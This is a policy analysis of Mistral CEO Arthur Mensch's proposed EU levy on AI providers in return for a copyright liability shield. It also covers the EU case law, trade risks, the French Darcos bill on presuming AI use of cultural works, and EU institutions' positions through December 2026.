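Finally, the exception must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests, and payment helps meet this condition. When diplomats added the test to the convention in Stockholm in 1967, their report said that making large numbers of photocopies in companies could be acceptable if the law required equitable remuneration. Wolters Kluwer notes that Senftleben takes a similar view of broad exceptions, provided that authors can still opt out.

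Mensch's shield would probably remove the opt-out. The post warns that a law which leaves authors no way to refuse may be disproportionate "regardless of the compensation offered". That seems too strong, since private copying levies already pay authors for copies they cannot forbid. But an AI provider may sell a product that competes with the authors whose work it copies, unlike a person who copies an album for her car.

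The post concludes that a law narrow enough to pass the test would give developers too little certainty, while one broad enough to be useful would probably fail. This is a serious problem for songs that a model stores and repeats, as in GEMA's cases, but less so for the ordinary copies made in training. A provider protected by a narrow law could still lose to GEMA, but it would no longer face claims over every forum thread in its dataset.

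The bigger difficulty is that Mensch's fund would not guarantee payment to the people whose interests the exception harms, and payment helps at this step only if it reaches them.

### Who has to be paid

The Court of Justice has faced this problem with private copying levies. It treats fair compensation as making up for harm, so the compensation belongs to the people harmed.

In *Luksan*, the producer of a documentary claimed levy money that Austrian law would otherwise have shared with its director. The Court held that the director is entitled to compensation from the start. He cannot waive it, and national law cannot presume that he has transferred it to the producer.

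*Reprobel* concerned Belgium's levy on copiers and printers, which Hewlett-Packard challenged after the collecting society Reprobel asked for 49.20 euros per multifunction printer. Belgium gave half of the money to publishers without requiring them to pass on any benefit to authors. The Court ruled that publishers could not take this share at the authors' expense. Publishers were not on the directive's list of people who own the reproduction right, so they suffered no harm for these purposes. The 2019 directive later allowed countries to give publishers a share.

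The ruling that helps Mensch most is *Amazon v Austro-Mechana* (2013). Austro-Mechana, an Austrian collecting society, wanted almost 1.9 million euros from Amazon for blank media sold in half a year. The Court accepted that half of the levy could go to social and cultural institutions. It reasoned that countries need not pay all the compensation in cash, and that such levies are imprecise anyway because nobody can tell which work each person copied. But the institutions could give their benefits only to people entitled to compensation, and could not exclude foreigners, whether by rule or in practice. The Court did not have to decide whether the whole levy could go to such institutions.

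A fund that pays only for new content would probably fail as compensation under these rulings. It would leave out many authors whose works AI providers had copied, and it could give a grant to a student with a first film script even if no provider had ever copied her work. The scheme would be much closer to the Austrian one if collecting societies paid half of the money to authors of existing works and the fund spent the rest to benefit the same group.

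The rulings also restrict who has to pay. A country can collect a private copying levy on all blank media only if practical difficulties justify it and buyers who don't use the media for private copying can get a refund. By analogy, a provider that trained only on licensed or public domain works should be able to claim an exemption, but Mensch's flat percentage doesn't include one. Agence Europe's *Not all taxpayers can be forced to pay copyright compensation* (2016) reported that the Court had also ruled out financing private copying compensation from general state funds. Mensch's levy avoids that problem because only providers would pay.

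All these cases interpret a 2001 directive about other kinds of copying. Legislators could write new rules for AI, as they did for publishers after *Reprobel*, and judges would then test those rules mainly against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 17 of the Charter protects property, including intellectual property. The law can take property away only in the public interest and for fair compensation, but it can also regulate how owners use their property. Judges would have to decide whether ending authors' right to refuse AI training takes their property away or only regulates its use. If they decided it only regulates use, they might allow a fund for new work.

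Even then, the fund could prevent the levy from being passed by majority vote under Article 114. That article does not apply to "fiscal provisions", and judges look at what a law does rather than what its drafters call it. A percentage of revenue paid into a central fund, from which no particular author can claim anything, looks a lot like a tax. The EU did use Article 114 to create, by majority, a common fund that banks pay into for winding up failing banks, though. But Germany doubted that legal basis, and governments put the rules for transferring and pooling the money into a separate treaty.

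Mensch's preferred way of spending the money could therefore bring back the national veto. Paying authors directly would make the levy easier to defend in court and probably easier to pass.

### A condition of selling in the EU

A remuneration right for copying works badly when the copying happened outside the EU, because European law may not cover it. Legislators could avoid this problem by requiring any company that supplies an AI model commercially in the EU to pay a percentage of its EU revenue, wherever it trained the model. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) combines this kind of condition with a remuneration right.

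The AI Act's copyright duties already apply to providers on this basis. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for breaching them, and can order it to withdraw a model from the market. A levy law could give the Commission the same powers. Legislators would probably rely on Article 114 again, so the doubt about fiscal provisions would remain.

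American companies could object that the EU was charging them for something they had done lawfully at home. If a court in California rules that their training is fair use, they owe authors nothing for it there, and they may see a European levy on the same training as an attempt to overrule that court.

The EU would have a fairly good answer to this objection, because the levy would take a share of European sales only and would not regulate how companies train models outside the EU. In that respect it is less intrusive than the AI Act, under which providers are expected to respect European opt-outs wherever they train. The objection would be stronger if the rate depended on what a company had copied, since the EU would then need to examine training abroad.

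A dispute over aircraft emissions suggests that a sound legal case may not be enough. The EU decided that from 2012 airlines would need emission permits for the whole of any flight to or from an EU airport, including the part outside EU airspace. American airlines challenged the rule, and in December 2011 the Court of Justice upheld it because it applied only to planes that used EU airports. China then barred its airlines from complying without government permission, and the US Congress authorised its government to impose a similar ban. The EU suspended the rule for flights to and from countries outside Europe.

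### Trade law and American retaliation

The levy's rate should be easy to defend under trade law. WTO rules require the EU to treat foreign service suppliers no worse than its own in the sectors it has opened to them, and Mensch would charge Mistral and OpenAI the same percentage. France's digital tax is more vulnerable because it applies only to companies with digital revenue of at least 750 million euros worldwide and 25 million in France, most of which are American. Exempting start-ups or open-weight models from the AI levy would weaken this defence, because many of the companies that benefited would be European.

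The fund is harder to defend. WTO rules also require countries to give foreign authors broadly the same copyright protection as their own. If the EU took away an American novelist's right to refuse and let only Europeans apply for grants, she would have a reasonable complaint. Payments through collecting societies could include her. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that Ireland could not exclude American performers from their share of the fees for playing recorded music, because EU legislators had not authorized the exclusion.

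However, the US government is unlikely to wait for a WTO ruling. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce, including services, and respond with tariffs. USTR must ask the other government for talks. In a case about German drug prices, USTR (2026) also took written comments until 10 August and scheduled a hearing for 22 September.

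USTR used Section 301 against the French digital tax in 2019 and threatened duties of up to 100% on goods such as champagne, but France kept the tax. Canada dropped its own digital tax under similar pressure in June 2025, hours before it was due to take effect.

The EU's 2025 trade deal with the United States did not end the dispute. Jamieson Greer, the head of USTR, said the deal contained language against discrimination toward American digital companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). Later, in December 2025, USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. The firms USTR named included SAP, Spotify and Mistral, according to Accounting Today. Three months later, Mensch proposed a levy that mostly American companies would pay.

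In mid-June 2026, Trump threatened 100% tariffs on French wine and champagne over the 3% tax, Feng (2026) reported in the Chinese business news site Yicai. On 26 June he extended the threat to all goods from any country that taxed American digital services, and said the tariffs would override existing trade deals, according to South China Morning Post's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax* (2026). The EU had just ratified its trade deal with Washington, and Stan (2026) reported in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* that Brussels would not give way.

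In July the Commission fined Google 890 million euros under its competition rules for digital markets. The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU (Hallam, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*). Transport Topics expected such an investigation to take months (*Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*). In late November USTR proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027. This proposal concerned manufacturing practices in 14 economies rather than digital taxes (Financial News, 2026, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*).

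Governments take such threats seriously because of the amounts involved. The EU exported about 530 billion euros of goods to the United States in 2024. Raising tariffs on those goods by one percentage point would add 5.3 billion euros a year in duties, more than thirty times the $150 million that OpenAI and Anthropic might pay under a 1% levy. American importers would bear part of the cost, but a minister from a country that exports cars or medicines would still hesitate to vote for the levy.

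Calling the levy a remuneration right would not help much with this, because Section 301 covers almost any kind of foreign government policy. Sharing the money with American authors, record companies and film studios might help more, because it would give them a reason to defend the levy in Washington.

| Legal form | Voting rule | Main legal risk | Who could receive the money |
|---|---|---|---|
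| Tax | All 27 governments; Parliament gives an opinion | The liability shield would need a separate copyright law | Anyone the legislature chooses, including people making new work |
| Remuneration right | Qualified majority of governments, plus Parliament | The shield could fail the three-step test | Authors and other rights holders, with perhaps half going to cultural funds that benefit them |
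| Condition of selling in the EU | Qualified majority of governments, plus Parliament, unless judges treat the charge as a tax | Judges could treat the charge as a tax, and foreign governments could call it extraterritorial | Rights holders, if the law also gives them a remuneration right; a fund for new work alone would make the charge look more like a tax |

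## Mistral and the French bill on AI training, April to November 2026

When Mensch proposed his levy in March 2026, the French Senate was already working on a different response to the same complaints. In December 2025, six senators, ranging from the conservative right to the Communists, had introduced a bill to make AI providers easier to sue (Darcos, Evren and colleagues, *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’exploitation des contenus culturels*, 2025). People call it the Darcos bill, after Senator Laure Darcos. Mensch opposes it, and by November 2026 he was recommending his levy to the French as the better option.

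### What the bill would change

The bill's main rule is the presumption of use that Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier proposed in 2025, and it does not require anyone to pay. Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026) explains that the presumption creates no new intellectual property right and only changes the rules of evidence. At present, an author who sues an AI provider has to prove that the provider used her work, although the provider holds nearly all the evidence.

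Under the version in the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a claimant in a civil case would need only a clue (*indice*) making it plausible that an AI provider had used a work. The clue could come from the system's development, deployment or output. The court would then presume the provider had used the work unless the provider proved otherwise.

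The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also advises on draft laws, distinguished use from infringement in its opinion of 19 March. A judge would still have to decide whether the use was illegal, so a provider could still invoke the text and data mining exception. The Conseil also found that France could pass the bill alone, because EU countries set their own rules of evidence. On its advice, senators limited the presumption to civil cases and extended it to lawsuits already in progress.

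### A chatbot that recites a novel

Suppose a novelist types the first line of her fourth chapter into a chatbot, asks it to continue, and gets 300 words that match the printed book almost exactly. She sues the provider in Paris. Such a match is realistic. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (Maurel, 2026), the report on the bill for the National Assembly, mentions American researchers who got several AI systems to recite long extracts from protected books.

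She first has to show that the book is hers, which is easy because French law already presumes that the person named on the cover is the author. She then gives the court the chatbot's answer and the matching pages. Under the bill, the match would make it plausible that the provider had used the novel, so the court would presume that it had.

The provider could try to prove the opposite. If the novelist had pasted the chapter into the conversation herself, the provider could show this from its logs. Otherwise, it could let a court-appointed expert search the training data for passages from the book. Finding none would be good evidence if the expert had seen all the data. Jean Bodart, a deputy whose group supports the bill, worries that a company could hand over a partial or cleaned-up dataset and the judge couldn't tell.

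The provider would not be helped by showing that the chapter came from a discussion forum and not from the publisher's website, since it would still have used the novel. Saying that the chatbot had looked the chapter up online while answering might not help either, because the bill covers more than training. Éric Bothorel, a deputy from President Macron's party, tried to restrict the bill to the development of AI systems, but the Assembly's culture committee rejected his amendment.

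If the presumption stands, the novelist has shown only that the provider used her work. On Szpunar's reading, the provider would owe her nothing for the training copies if the page was lawfully accessible and nobody had opted out. The provider would have more trouble with the recited passages, because the Munich court refused to apply the exception to memorised songs. French judges need not follow that court, however.

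Where the company trained its model also matters. Under EU rules on cross-border claims, legal presumptions come from whichever country's law governs the claim. American law governs copying in Virginia, so the French presumption probably would not apply to it. The novelist could still sue over what the chatbot shows people in France. But a company that trains in France, as Mistral does, would face the presumption for its training copies as well.

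### How much proof is enough

The bill would accept much weaker evidence than a recited chapter. Maurel thinks proof that a company used pirate libraries should count, and that output "in the style of" an artist could count too. As an example, he cites the many AI images imitating the Japanese animation studio Ghibli in March 2025.

Bodart objects that a model can pick up a style indirectly, without processing the artist's own works. He is right, and a court that accepted style alone would be presuming far too much. Prisca Thevenot, another deputy from Macron's party, proposed requiring several serious and consistent clues. Maurel replied that creators would then have to prove what the presumption was meant to spare them from proving. A possible compromise was to require a single serious clue. Scam (2026) describes the bill in similar terms in its appeal for it, referring to "serious" clues,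 although that word does not appear in the Senate's rule.

AI companies also argue that they cannot find a particular work among billions of pieces of scraped data. This is less convincing, because engineers already search training data for duplicate passages. Béatrice Piron, a deputy who backs the bill, says that providers would only need to keep a register of what they train on. That seems reasonable for future models, but it does little to help a company that kept poor records in 2023 and now faces a lawsuit over a model from that year. The committee rejected even a six-month delay before the law took effect.

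### Why creators want the presumption

Supporters mainly argue that creators cannot prove what is in secret training data. The AI Act's public summaries were supposed to help, but the European Commission's template asks providers to list only the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The forum with the novelist's chapters could easily be missing from the list.

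*Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have lifted the presumption for any provider that met the AI Act's transparency duties. A company could then have published its incomplete list of sites and escaped the presumption for every site left out. The committee rejected this amendment as well.

Maurel calls the presumption a substitute for full transparency, which only the EU could impose. He expects a revision of EU law to take three to five years and thinks that would be too late. The bill also covers recordings by performers, and Adami's *Vote transpartisan de la proposition de loi IA au Sénat* (2026) welcomed it on their behalf.

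Supporters also expect the presumption to push companies to negotiate. The French government organised talks between AI providers and rights holders in June 2025, but they failed. A provider that might have to prove in court what it did not use would have more reason to sign a licence first. Two deputies told the committee that the prospect of the law had already revived negotiations, but they named no deals, so their statement is weak evidence.

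Opponents predict many lawsuits. Maurel answers that litigation is too expensive for rights holders to sue casually. That is true of individual novelists, but it also weakens their threat to sue. The pressure would have to come from collecting societies and large publishers, which could afford a few test cases and might need to win only one or two.

### Two missed votes

The Senate adopted the bill unanimously on 8 April, but on 12 May the party leaders who set the National Assembly's agenda declined to schedule it, according to ActuIA's *Darcos Bill Dismissed in the Assembly* (2026). The head of the SACD, the dramatists' society, alleged that Mensch and the AI researcher Yann LeCun had met leaders of the parliamentary groups to oppose the bill. Neither man had publicly confirmed this at the time. On the afternoon of 12 May, Mensch testified to the parliamentary inquiry but did not discuss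 the bill.

The Communist-led group put the bill on the Assembly's agenda for 11 June, its day as an opposition group to choose what is debated. The culture committee approved the bill unchanged on 2 June. Maurel had resisted every amendment because both chambers must adopt the same text. Sending a changed version back to the Senate might have delayed the law until after the break for the 2027 presidential election.

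The left and the centrist Democrats supported the bill, and the speaker for the conservative Republicans defended it. The far-right National Rally opposed it, and its speaker, Roger Chudeau, compared it to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. A month later, the parliamentary mission he chaired published a report recommending the same kind of presumption. Macron's party was divided. Thevenot said the bill did not meet the challenge, while her colleague Céline Calvez, who wrote the mission's report, promised to vote for it.

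Deputies from Macron's group then filed about 110 amendments for the June debate, Le Fil IA reports. At three minutes each, these would have taken five and a half hours, and a group's reserved day ends at midnight. Cécile Rap-Veber, who runs Sacem, called the amendments obstruction. The Assembly ran out of time before it reached the bill. Burnod (2026), in *Assemblée nationale*, found this unsurprising.

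The Socialists tried again on their own day, 19 November. Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026) reports that the committee had adopted a compromise amendment the day before. The amendment still needed the approval of the full Assembly, and any change to the Senate's wording would have sent the bill back to the Senate, which Maurel wanted to avoid. The National Rally responded with a series of sub-amendments, which Burnod's *PPL Darcos* (2026) describes as another attempt to slow the bill down. The deputies ran out of time again, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026). The bill had now failed twice to get a vote, although several groups in the Assembly had promised to support it.

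### Mensch's objections and the lobbying

Shortly before the November debate, Mensch restated his opposition on LinkedIn, arguing that the bill would harm France's technological sovereignty, industrial competitiveness and defence capabilities. He said he preferred a levy. He had also warned that the law would affect where Mistral puts its operations, according to Atlantico's *Loi Darcos et IA, vers l’exil des data centers* (2026), an opinion piece by the engineer Anaël Baulard.

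He made the sovereignty and defence arguments more fully in his May testimony, recorded by the Assemblée nationale. He said that armies now use AI in their operations centres, and that a country that has to import it could lose access.

The competitiveness argument is the best of the three. Mistral trains in France and many of its rivals do not, so the presumption would probably weigh more heavily on Mistral. Baulard makes much the same point. Several deputies said that Mistral was not their target, and Piron noted that it mainly serves businesses and does not make music. But the bill does not exempt Mistral, so these statements would not protect it from a publisher's claim. Another deputy told the committee that the publisher Nouveau Monde Éditions accuses Mistral of using more than 200 of its books.

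The defence argument is weaker. Maurel, relying on the Conseil d'État, says that organisations that only use AI, including the armed forces ministry, could easily avoid liability. The army could still suffer if lawsuits seriously damaged Mistral, but that depends on Mistral losing them. In January Mistral's Audrey Herblin-Stoop told deputies that the company can train its models because of the text and data mining exception. If Mistral has respected every opt-out and avoided pirated sources, a presumption that it used a book would not by itself make it liable, but its legal risk is much greater if it has ignored opt-outs or used pirated sources.

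Like the trade association AFNUM, the government preferred negotiation to lawsuits. Its culture and AI ministers had reservations about the bill and suggested changes to EU law. But the 2025 talks had failed, and AFNUM opposed the measure meant to give rights holders more leverage in the next round.

Digital companies also warned that some AI models might leave France, but Boero (2026) pointed out in *Les Français privés de certaines IA* that they named none. Maurel recalled similar warnings about Netflix when Europe considered making streaming platforms invest in local productions. Netflix stayed and, he says, has 15 million subscribers. The threat has some basis, since Meta and Apple have both delayed AI features in Europe over other rules, though delaying features is much less drastic than leaving.

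Google took a softer approach in public. Sébastien Missoffe, the head of Google France, planned to meet deputies at a Paris event on 24 November that would present the company as a partner of creators, according to La Lettre's *Google lobbies against making AI firms pay for cultural content* (2026). The bill would make AI companies pay for content only indirectly, by making them more likely to lose in court or settle, though the article describes it as forcing them to pay.

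### A stronger claim or no claim

The bill and the levy would have opposite effects on what a rights holder's claim is worth. Roughly, before legal costs, that value is

*V = D × u × w*

where *D* is the damages at stake, *u* is the chance of proving that the provider used the works, and *w* is the chance that the court then finds the use illegal.

A publisher with 200 books and illustrative damages of 1,000 euros a book would have a *D* of 200,000 euros. With a 10% chance of proving use and a 50% chance of winning after that, its claim would be worth 10,000 euros, too little to justify spending 40,000 euros on lawyers. If the presumption raised the chance of proving use, *u*, to 80%, the claim would be worth 80,000 euros. The publisher could then credibly threaten to sue, and the provider would have a reason to offer it a licence.

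Mensch's liability shield would reduce *w* to zero for training on material accessible on the web. Even if the publisher proved that the provider had trained on all 200 books, it would have nothing to bargain with and could only hope for money from the fund. If Szpunar is right about Article 4, *w* is already close to zero for lawfully accessible books whose owners have not opted out, so the Darcos bill would do little for those owners.

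France can change its own rules of evidence, but only the EU could grant the shield. If French deputies rejected the bill because they preferred the levy, they would get neither for the time being, which would benefit a company that wants to avoid lawsuits.

France could have both a presumption and a levy, as long as paying the levy did not shield AI companies from liability. Arthur Delaporte, a Socialist deputy, told the committee he wanted to tax the digital giants to finance future works and also secure fair payment for past ones. Mistral would then pay into the fund and could still lose to Nouveau Monde Éditions in court, which is presumably why Mensch has not proposed this.

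## What the EU institutions have said, March to December 2026

Only the EU could grant the liability shield that Mensch wants, and by early December 2026 none of its institutions had backed his levy. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 governments meet, then amend and adopt them.

Parliament, the Commission and more than half of the governments all want better pay for creators. Mensch's levy is only one way to provide it, and Parliament had rejected something very similar ten days before he proposed it.

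### Parliament's resolution of 10 March

Parliament cannot propose a law itself, but it can ask the Commission to. It did so on 10 March 2026 in a resolution on copyright and generative AI, which members adopted by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU’s creative sector*. Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat in charge of the text, had also steered the 2019 Copyright Directive through Parliament. The resolution has no immediate legal consequences, as Communia's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) points out. (Communia is an association that campaigns for the public domain.)

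Members of the European Parliament agreed with Mensch that the opt-out works badly. Their resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), called opt-outs "often impractical". Mensch had blamed copies that spread online beyond anyone's control, but members mostly blamed AI companies. They wrote that there was evidence of widespread violations, including the use of pirated sources, disregard for opt-outs and failure to seek licences.

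Members want rights holders to stay free to refuse the use of their work for AI training, and to set their own price if they agree to it. They asked the Commission to help establish voluntary collective licences for each sector, open to individual creators and small companies. The EU Intellectual Property Office would manage a list of opt-outs in a few standard formats.

Members also want providers to publish an itemised list of every protected work they have used. If a provider did not meet its transparency duties, courts would presume it had used the work in question unless it proved otherwise. The Darcos bill contains a similar presumption, but to invoke it a French author would need some indication that the provider had used her work. Under Parliament's version, the provider's failure to disclose would be enough, and a provider that disclosed everything would be exempt from the presumption.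 Bothorel's amendment to the French bill would have offered a similar exemption in return for much less disclosure.

Under these rules, a novelist could check the provider's list for her book, or sue if there was no list. If she won, the provider would pay her reasonable legal costs, which few novelists can afford.

The list is the weak point. Copyright does not require registration, so a great many forum posts and holiday photographs are protected. A complete list would have billions of entries, many with no identifiable owner, and providers would surely say nobody could compile it. A list of books, films and recordings would be more realistic.

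### Applying EU law to training abroad

Members also took up the complaint about foreign rivals. They want EU copyright law to apply to any generative AI system on the EU market, wherever it was trained, and they want to bar systems whose providers have broken it.

The Commission already accepts part of this. In February, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, told members that providers must respect European opt-outs even if they train elsewhere, according to *Commission states that GPAI models trained without respecting rights reservations*, a notice from AEPO-ARTIS, an association of performers' collecting societies. Parliament would extend the principle from opt-outs to all of copyright law. Its members added in the preamble that this should go only as far as EU and international law permit, and how far that is remains highly debatable.

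If Parliament's resolution were put into law, it would largely resolve Mensch's complaint that American companies train under looser rules, because they would face stricter ones. Mensch, however, wants looser rules for every company that pays the levy. Under Parliament's approach, Mistral would still have to respect opt-outs and defend itself in court.

If Szpunar's reading of Article 4 is right, extending EU law to training in Virginia would add little to what Virkkunen says the AI Act already requires. The exceptions would be pirated books and songs that a model has memorised.

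### Why the resolution counts against the levy

Parliament addressed levies most clearly in a paragraph about past training. Members asked the Commission to examine whether providers could pay immediately for works they had already used, in areas where no licensing market yet exists. The obligation would last until broader reforms were in place. In the same paragraph, members opposed any proposal to give providers a global training licence in return for a flat-rate payment.

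Mensch could argue that this does not describe his levy, because the law itself would protect the provider without anyone granting a licence, and because the payment would rise with revenue. The first point is a technicality, since the provider would still make one payment and be free to train on everything. The second is slightly stronger, but the payment would not depend on whose works the provider had used or what they were worth. Members wrote that the price should be proportionate and negotiated in good faith with rights holders or their representatives, whereas the law would fix the levy's percentage.

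The paragraph can also be read as ruling out a flat rate only for past training. Parliament's press release partly supports this reading, since it mentions the global licence only to reject it as a way of paying for past use. But elsewhere in the resolution, members insisted that rights holders must be able to refuse and to set their own price, and they put no time limit on either demand. It is hard to see how they could have accepted Mensch's terms for future training.

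Members can't have been responding to Mensch, who published his op-ed ten days later, but the idea was not new to them. France Digitale had proposed something similar in 2024, and a 2025 study for Parliament had recommended an exception with a right to payment. Members listed that study among the documents they had considered but did not take up its recommendation. Communia reports that nobody tabled further amendments between the committee vote and the final vote, so no group tried to soften the wording on flat-rate payments at that stage.

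The resolution doesn't explain how the payment for past training would work. AI companies can't negotiate with most owners of web pages, and these owners don't belong to collecting societies. Parliament would have to leave them out or let somebody set a standard rate for them, and a standard rate for millions of unidentified works would look a lot like the flat-rate payment that Parliament opposes. Communia calls the resolution incoherent, which seems fair on this point.

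Two other passages are closer to Mensch's thinking. Members want payments for using protected works to raise enough money for European art and culture to thrive, which is also the purpose of his fund. They also asked the Commission to consider requiring AI providers to compensate news outlets if their systems demonstrably divert readers and revenue. This could become a compulsory payment, but the money would go to the outlets that lost readers, and the provider would get no protection from copyright claims in return.

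Parliament could still change its mind. Its members often accept in negotiations with governments what they have opposed in a resolution, and a levy with an opt-out and payments to authors might win over some of the 460. But there was no sign of this by December. On 1 December, Parliament's culture committee adopted recommendations on AI and the creative sector with 21 votes in favour and three abstentions (Schlinger, 2026, *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten*). The committee wanted a transparent licensing market and full compliance with copyright law in publicly funded AI projects. It also asked the Commission to assess how AI affects creators' bargaining power.

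Hélder Sousa Silva, the Portuguese member responsible for the text, said before the vote that artists must keep the right to refuse the use of their works in training. He wanted to enforce existing rules first, look for clear gaps, and ask for targeted legislation where necessary. The recommendations came only from a committee and concern a planned Commission strategy rather than a law, but they suggest that Parliament's views on consent had not changed much in the nine months since the resolution.

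### Did the Commission "tend to agree"?

The claim that the Commission was "tending to agree" with Mensch comes from the summary at the top of ITPro's article. The article itself cites no commissioner, official or Commission document, and its only evidence is Parliament's resolution.

The article does not present the resolution as support for the levy. After explaining Mensch's plan, it notes that individual creators would not be paid for their work, although most of them consider such payment crucial. It adds that the EU "is moving in that direction", meaning towards paying individual creators. It then correctly reports that Parliament rejected a global licence for a flat-rate payment. The summary seems to confuse the two institutions and miss the point of the comparison.

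Commission officials were saying something quite different that month. Emmanuelle du Chalard, who heads the Commission's copyright unit, told an audience in Brussels that it was premature to say whether a new law was necessary. According to LexisNexis' *EU copyright and AI* (2026), published five days after the op-ed, she saw no need for new rights or exceptions and preferred rules that would help people exercise and enforce the rights they already have. Mensch's shield would need a new exception, or at least a much wider version of Article 4. A head of unit does not decide policy, but her remarks are better evidence of the Commission's thinking than a magazine's summary.

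In May, Virkkunen told culture ministers that the Commission knew creators were struggling to control the use of their works and get fair pay, and that she was "willing to consider new measures" for them, according to Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI*. She also said that the Commission was looking closely at the text and data mining exception. Her remarks are as consistent with easier licensing or tougher enforcement as with a levy.

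The European Commission did not mention a levy in its formal reply to Parliament's resolution, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), and it neither endorsed nor disputed Parliament's objection to a flat-rate licence. It promised to explore measures that would make licences easier to conclude. It also wanted creators' pay to respect the market value of their works, which would be difficult under a levy that ignores which works a provider used. The published file is dated July, but officials probably wrote most of it in the spring, because it describes early June as still to come.

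Neither the Commission nor any commissioner is known to have supported or rejected Mensch's levy, so "undecided" would be a fairer description than "opposed".

Journalists often call both Parliament and the Commission "Brussels", which makes them easy to confuse. In December the French trade publication Satellifacts wrote in *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) that "Bruxelles" had already called for AI companies to pay creators, without saying which institution it meant. Parliament had called for this in March. The Commission had said that it wanted to improve creators' pay, which commits it to much less.

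### The Commission's two aims

On 13 May, the day after Virkkunen spoke to the ministers, the Commission published a call for evidence, an early step in which it describes a problem and invites comments. The call was open until 25 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules*. The Commission wanted to improve the conditions for paying creators while "making it easier for providers of generative AI to access copyright-protected content", as quoted by Open Future.

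Open Future notes that these aims conflict. Stronger opt-outs would give authors more control but leave AI companies with less to train on, and a broader exception would do the reverse. Mensch's levy is one attempt to achieve both, which is the best reason to think the Commission might eventually consider it.

So far, though, the Commission has been looking mainly at licences. It wants to make licensing between rights holders and AI providers easier, according to its summary of the plan, reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU law. Wolters Kluwer's *Europe's next copyright reform moves a step closer to reality* reports that the specific suggestions include providing more information about the content that providers use and promoting mediation or arbitration when the two sides can't agree on a licence. The Commission also listed steps towards appropriate pay for creators, but didn't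 choose a method.

Mediation might help a newspaper that is already talking to an AI company, but it would not help a poet whom no company has approached. Arbitration could matter more if an arbitrator could impose a licence and a price on both sides, but then the publisher would lose the right to refuse. The result would be much like a compulsory licence for one catalogue at a time. The Commission has so far talked only of promoting these procedures, so companies could presumably decline to take part.

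The Commission is also considering a register of opt-outs that would use digital fingerprints to find the stray copies Mensch complains about. Officials wrote in their reply to Parliament that they were finishing a feasibility study.

The register would have to be optional for authors. The Berne Convention does not let countries make the enjoyment of copyright depend on formalities such as registration, and the officials said they wanted to avoid circumventing the convention. An author who had never heard of the register would therefore need some other valid way to opt out, and companies could still miss her books.

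### The autumn consultation

A second consultation ran from 29 September to 3 November. The European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis* lists AI as one of four subjects, alongside online piracy, payments for recorded music and copyright in research. The Commission invited answers from groups including rights holders, AI providers, collecting societies, research organisations, consumer groups and national authorities.

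The questionnaire, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has three pages on generative AI. One is general, one covers licensing and enforcement, and one covers AI imitations of performers. None of the headings mentions a levy, a fund or a remuneration right, though a question about compulsory payment could easily come under "licensing". The headings show that the Commission organised the subject around licences and enforcement, as it had in May.

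Anyone who wanted a levy could say so in the consultation, but it was not a test of Mensch's proposal. Open Future submitted a detailed plan for a levy, which differs from Mensch's in several ways.

### Fifteen governments ask for a law

National governments have moved faster than the Commission. Germany, Austria, Spain, Estonia, Greece, Portugal, Slovenia and Slovakia put copyright and AI on the agenda of the culture ministers' meeting on 12 May. Agence Europe reports that Ernest Urtasun, the Spanish minister, wanted more transparency, and clarity about the scope of Article 4 and when companies may train on protected works. The other ministers who spoke supported him. Portugal asked for fair remuneration, and Croatia wanted a "fast and targeted" revision of EU law.

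By 17 November, Germany and ten other countries were urging the Commission to propose new legislation, according to Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026). On 19 November, Burnod expected twelve countries to sign and reported that French rights holders were pressing President Macron and his government to support the initiative. France had joined by the ministers' meeting on 20 November, when the total reached fifteen. Poland and Spain also supported the initiative, according to Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026), as did Austria and the Netherlands, according to Schlinger's *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* (2026).

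They asked the Commission to propose, as soon as possible, a law strengthening copyright in the age of AI. Wolfram Weimer, the German culture minister, said that creative diversity must not be a free raw material for the AI industry, and that anyone who uses creators' work must pay appropriately for it. He also called for transparency, strong copyright and fair competition.

Reports of the initiative mention neither a levy nor a liability shield. The other fourteen governments asked for a law, but in doing so they did not endorse Germany's own payment plan. Tobias Holzmüller, the head of GEMA, welcomed the initiative as progress on legislation against the theft of protected content. GEMA has sued AI companies, so he would probably have been less pleased if the ministers had offered them protection from its lawsuits.

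Fifteen countries are just enough for a qualified majority in the Council, provided they represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany, France, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands and Austria together have about 265 million of the EU's 450 million people, or 59%. If the other five countries that called for the May debate also signed, the total would be about 295 million, slightly more than 65%, even without counting the remaining four. So the supporters may already have the votes to pass a copyright law without Ireland or any other reluctant government.

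The governments would still have to agree on the text. A government that wants "fair remuneration" may mean easier licensing, a remuneration right or a fund. France's position is especially hard to predict, because its ministers also have to consider Mistral's interests.

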